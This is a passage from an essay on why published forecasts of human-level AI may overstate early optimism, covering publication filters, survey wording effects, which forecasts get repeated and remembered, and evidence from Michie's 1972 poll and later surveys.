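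Tetlock's finding about the media probably applies to AI as well. *Life* printed a vivid forecast, attributed to Minsky, of human-level AI in three to eight years, and mentioned only afterwards that many of his colleagues thought it somewhat wishful. The finding about accuracy is harder to apply, because Tetlock could compare experts on many questions that were soon settled, whereas forecasts of human-level AI all concern one event, decades away.

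Confident or famous forecasters don't always expect AI soon. A philosopher who is certain that machines will never think can be as entertaining as an engineer who promises thinking machines in ten years. Claude Shannon was at least as well known as Simon or Minsky in the early 1960s, but he suspected that even recognising patterns efficiently might need a new type of computer, which could be very hard to invent.

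### How a small minority can dominate the published forecasts

Michie's poll shows how much these filters could matter, because it recorded the opinions of scientists who might never have published a date. Sotala (2013) reports in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* that nobody expected human-level AI within five years, one person chose ten years, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. The forecast in *Life*, made about two years earlier, was more optimistic than nearly all of these answers.

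Suppose 30% of the scientists in the earliest group published their forecasts, 10% of the middle group did, and 3% of the latest group did. These rates are invented, but each group's share of the poll is real.

| Expected wait | Share of the poll | Rate of publishing | Forecasts published per 100 scientists | Share of published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 30% | 8.1 | 64% |
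| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 10% | 3.2 | 25% |
| More than 50 years | 42% | 3% | 1.3 | 10% |

The earliest group would supply about 64% of the published forecasts, although it makes up 27% of the scientists. The latest group is the largest in the poll but would supply only a tenth of the forecasts. Someone who read every published forecast would conclude that most experts expected human-level AI within twenty years.

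The general formula is

share of published forecasts = (share of scientists × rate of publishing) / sum of the same product over all groups

Only the ratios between the rates matter. If everyone published half as often, the last column would stay the same.

The tenfold difference between 30% and 3% could come from modest advantages at several stages. After someone joins the field, their forecast still has to pass through five: being voiced, published, repeated, remembered and listed. If early forecasts were 1.6 times as likely as late ones to get through each stage, they would be about ten times as likely (1.6⁵) to get through all five.

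### The gap between surveys and statements

AI Impacts tried to measure part of this effect by comparing surveys with statements that similar people had volunteered. Surveys should be less affected because people usually answer anonymously and with little effort, often decide to take part before they see the questions, and don't need to have something surprising to say.

For four comparisons, AI Impacts could set one median date against another.

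| Survey | Median in the survey | Median in similar people's statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| 2009 AGI conference | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |

The median of these four differences is nine years. In three other comparisons, the survey covered a mix of groups, and its forecast date fell within the range of those groups' statements. AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" on one page and as less than a decade on another.

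The matching was rough because AI Impacts looked only briefly into who had taken each survey and had few statements from people outside AI and futurism. Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data, so two of the four comparisons partly compare the same answers with themselves. Some of the gap may also be hidden because survey respondents are often asked for the year by which AI becomes more likely than not, while someone making a statement may mention a later year for some other reason.

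A much weaker filter than the one in the example is enough to produce a gap of ten years. If the answers to Michie's poll were spread evenly within the middle group, the median wait would be about 42 years. With publication rates of 19%, 14% and 10%, from the earliest group to the latest, the median among published forecasts would be about 32 years. The earliest group would then supply 37% of published forecasts instead of 64%. So if the filters of 1972 were like more recent ones, optimists were perhaps twice as likely as sceptics to publish, rather than ten times as likely.

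### The wording of a survey can matter more

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also move the answer by decades. The clearest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues.

In one survey question, researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some, chosen at random, gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The wait for a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. People who volunteer a forecast usually choose the year themselves, which is more like the first format. Forecasts from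 a survey that supplies the years could therefore look more cautious than public statements even without any selection effect.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for all occupations.

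A compiler could quote this survey as forecasting 2047, 2116, or 2027, the year by which it gives a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. These dates differ by much more than the decade between forecasts from surveys and forecasts from statements.

Only 15% of invited researchers took part, so the survey could still have attracted people with unusual opinions. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none that would change the results much. They had said little about the survey's content in the invitation, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

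### Which forecasts people repeat

People soon forget most forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of *The Economist*'s annual predictions, which people around the world read avidly each December and then forget. A few early AI forecasts are still quoted, and each new list tends to copy them from an older one. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, has the usual quotations from Simon in 1957 and Minsky in 1967. It also repeats the wrong date of 1965 for Simon's "any work" forecast and leaves out the proviso about championship rules from his chess forecast.

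The list's stated purpose is to help readers calibrate their expectations of current forecasts. It can't do that, because it includes only predictions that were far too optimistic and doesn't show what the rest of the field predicted.

Research on business forecasts suggests that people who make extreme predictions are also a poor sample of forecasters. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so someone who considers all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to a single clue predict them often and are occasionally right.

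Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones each make ten forecasts.

| Group | Forecasts | Extreme forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 careful forecasters | 800 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 reckless forecasters | 200 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

Careful forecasters are right in a quarter of their extreme predictions, and reckless forecasters in a tenth. But the reckless forecasters make so many more of them that they made six of the ten that came true.

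Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. The real forecasts were three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In an interview reprinted in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell says that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst record overall. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was celebrated for a success he credited to visiting a company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

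This research is about forecasters who were right, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to the failed forecasts that make up the usual lists of AI predictions. In the example, reckless forecasters are a fifth of the group but account for 54 of the 66 extreme failures. Someone who saw only those failures would learn almost nothing about the other 80 forecasters.

The study doesn't show that Simon or Minsky was reckless, since nobody has a long series of scored forecasts from either man. It also doesn't establish whether people repeat extreme forecasts more often than moderate ones. That seems very likely, but no one has measured it directly for AI.

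### Which forecasts people remember

Several experiments show that extreme cases come to mind more easily than ordinary ones. *The least likely of times* (Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson, 2005) reports three studies of how people remember events and predict their own feelings. PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes one of them, in which 62 subway passengers recalled times they had missed a train. Some were asked for any occasion, some for the worst, and some for any three. The occasions recalled by passengers asked for any one were just as bad as those recalled by passengers asked for the worst.

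All the passengers then predicted how they would feel if they missed a train that day. Those who had freely recalled one bad occasion made the gloomiest predictions. Those asked to recall their worst occasion made more moderate predictions, apparently because they knew their example was unusual.

If people remember forecasts in a similar way, someone trying to recall an old prediction about AI will remember an extreme one and assume it was typical. That would fit rwallace's recollection of "a number of people predicting 2000". The experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the passengers were remembering their own experiences and predicting their own emotions, rather than remembering what other people published and judging a whole field.

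Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, studied people who repeatedly chose between fixed and risky options. They proposed that people give too much weight to the largest gains and losses because they remember them best. This is a little closer to remembering a range of forecasts than recalling one bad day is, because it involves many numbers. But if people remember both extremes best, memory alone would preserve a forecast of 300 years as well as one of three. To explain why people mostly remember forecasts of early dates, we also need the filters described earlier, or the fact that only those forecasts have had time to fail.

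### What a list does to its readers

The subway study implies that a one-sided list shouldn't mislead readers who know it is one-sided. The title of *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* makes its selection clear, much as the researchers told one group of passengers to think of the worst occasion. *The Psychologist* reports that Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson recommended this kind of openness. When people can't avoid recalling an extreme case, it may help to ask for one openly, so that they know it is unrepresentative.

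A later experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company. Some first saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated, and others saw the same companies with co-founders who had dropped out. All the examples were true. Participants also read that there were plenty of examples of the opposite kind, and had to acknowledge this before continuing.

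People who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout. Most had medium or high confidence in their bets, and many made up reasons why dropouts or graduates do better. The 55-point difference probably overstates how much beliefs changed, because people could choose only one side and a small change of opinion may have reversed some bets.

Of these experiments, this one is most like reading a list of failed AI forecasts, since the examples were accurate and someone had chosen them to fit a pattern. The two studies differ on whether a warning helps, perhaps because the passengers could remember other missed trains, whereas most people who read five quotations about AI from the 1960s know of no others. If so, a warning works only if readers also have some idea of what the list left out, such as the 26 scientists in Michie's poll who expected human-level AI to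 take more than fifty years.

### Was the early optimism real?

Even so, the histories Muehlhauser read left him with the impression that some of the earliest AI researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that young AI scientists believed the essence of great chess playing was the core of human intellectual behaviour, so building a program that mastered chess would solve most of the problem. Another history reports that most early researchers expected to find out within years how people think.

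The researchers' later change of mind is further evidence that optimism was not limited to a few quotable people. Daniel Crevier writes that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". However, histories tend to feature a field's best-known members, so they may give too much weight to the same people as the lists do.

Elicited forecasts show some optimism too. About a quarter of the scientists in Michie's poll, who were not selected for having published a date, expected human-level AI within twenty years. The poll came after several of the field's disappointments, so the share may well have been higher in 1960. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days but soon moved to roughly the views they held in 2015.

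Comparing volunteered forecasts with each other provides the strongest evidence that selection is only part of the explanation. The six forecasts from before 1980 all have horizons shorter than the edited database's median of 30 years. Filters of constant strength can't explain this, because forecasts from 2005 had to pass through them just as those from 1965 did.

The earlier calculations indicate roughly how strong the filters would have to be to produce those six forecasts by themselves. Suppose scientists in the 1960s held the same range of opinions as those in Michie's poll, again spread evenly within the middle group.

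| Filter | Chance that a published forecast is under 30 years | Chance that all six are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.3% |
| Optimists about twice as likely to publish | 48% | 1% |
| Optimists ten times as likely to publish | 73% | 15% |

With a filter as strong as AI Impacts' comparison implies, six short horizons in a row would be a remarkable coincidence, so the scientists of the 1960s were probably more optimistic than those of 1972. With the tenfold filter, six in a row would be unremarkable, and we could learn little from the database about any change of opinion. The founders influenced each other, which makes six similar forecasts less surprising whatever the filter's strength. Nobody has measured the filters for the 1960s, but they would have to have been far stronger than the recent ones to explain the early forecasts without any real optimism.
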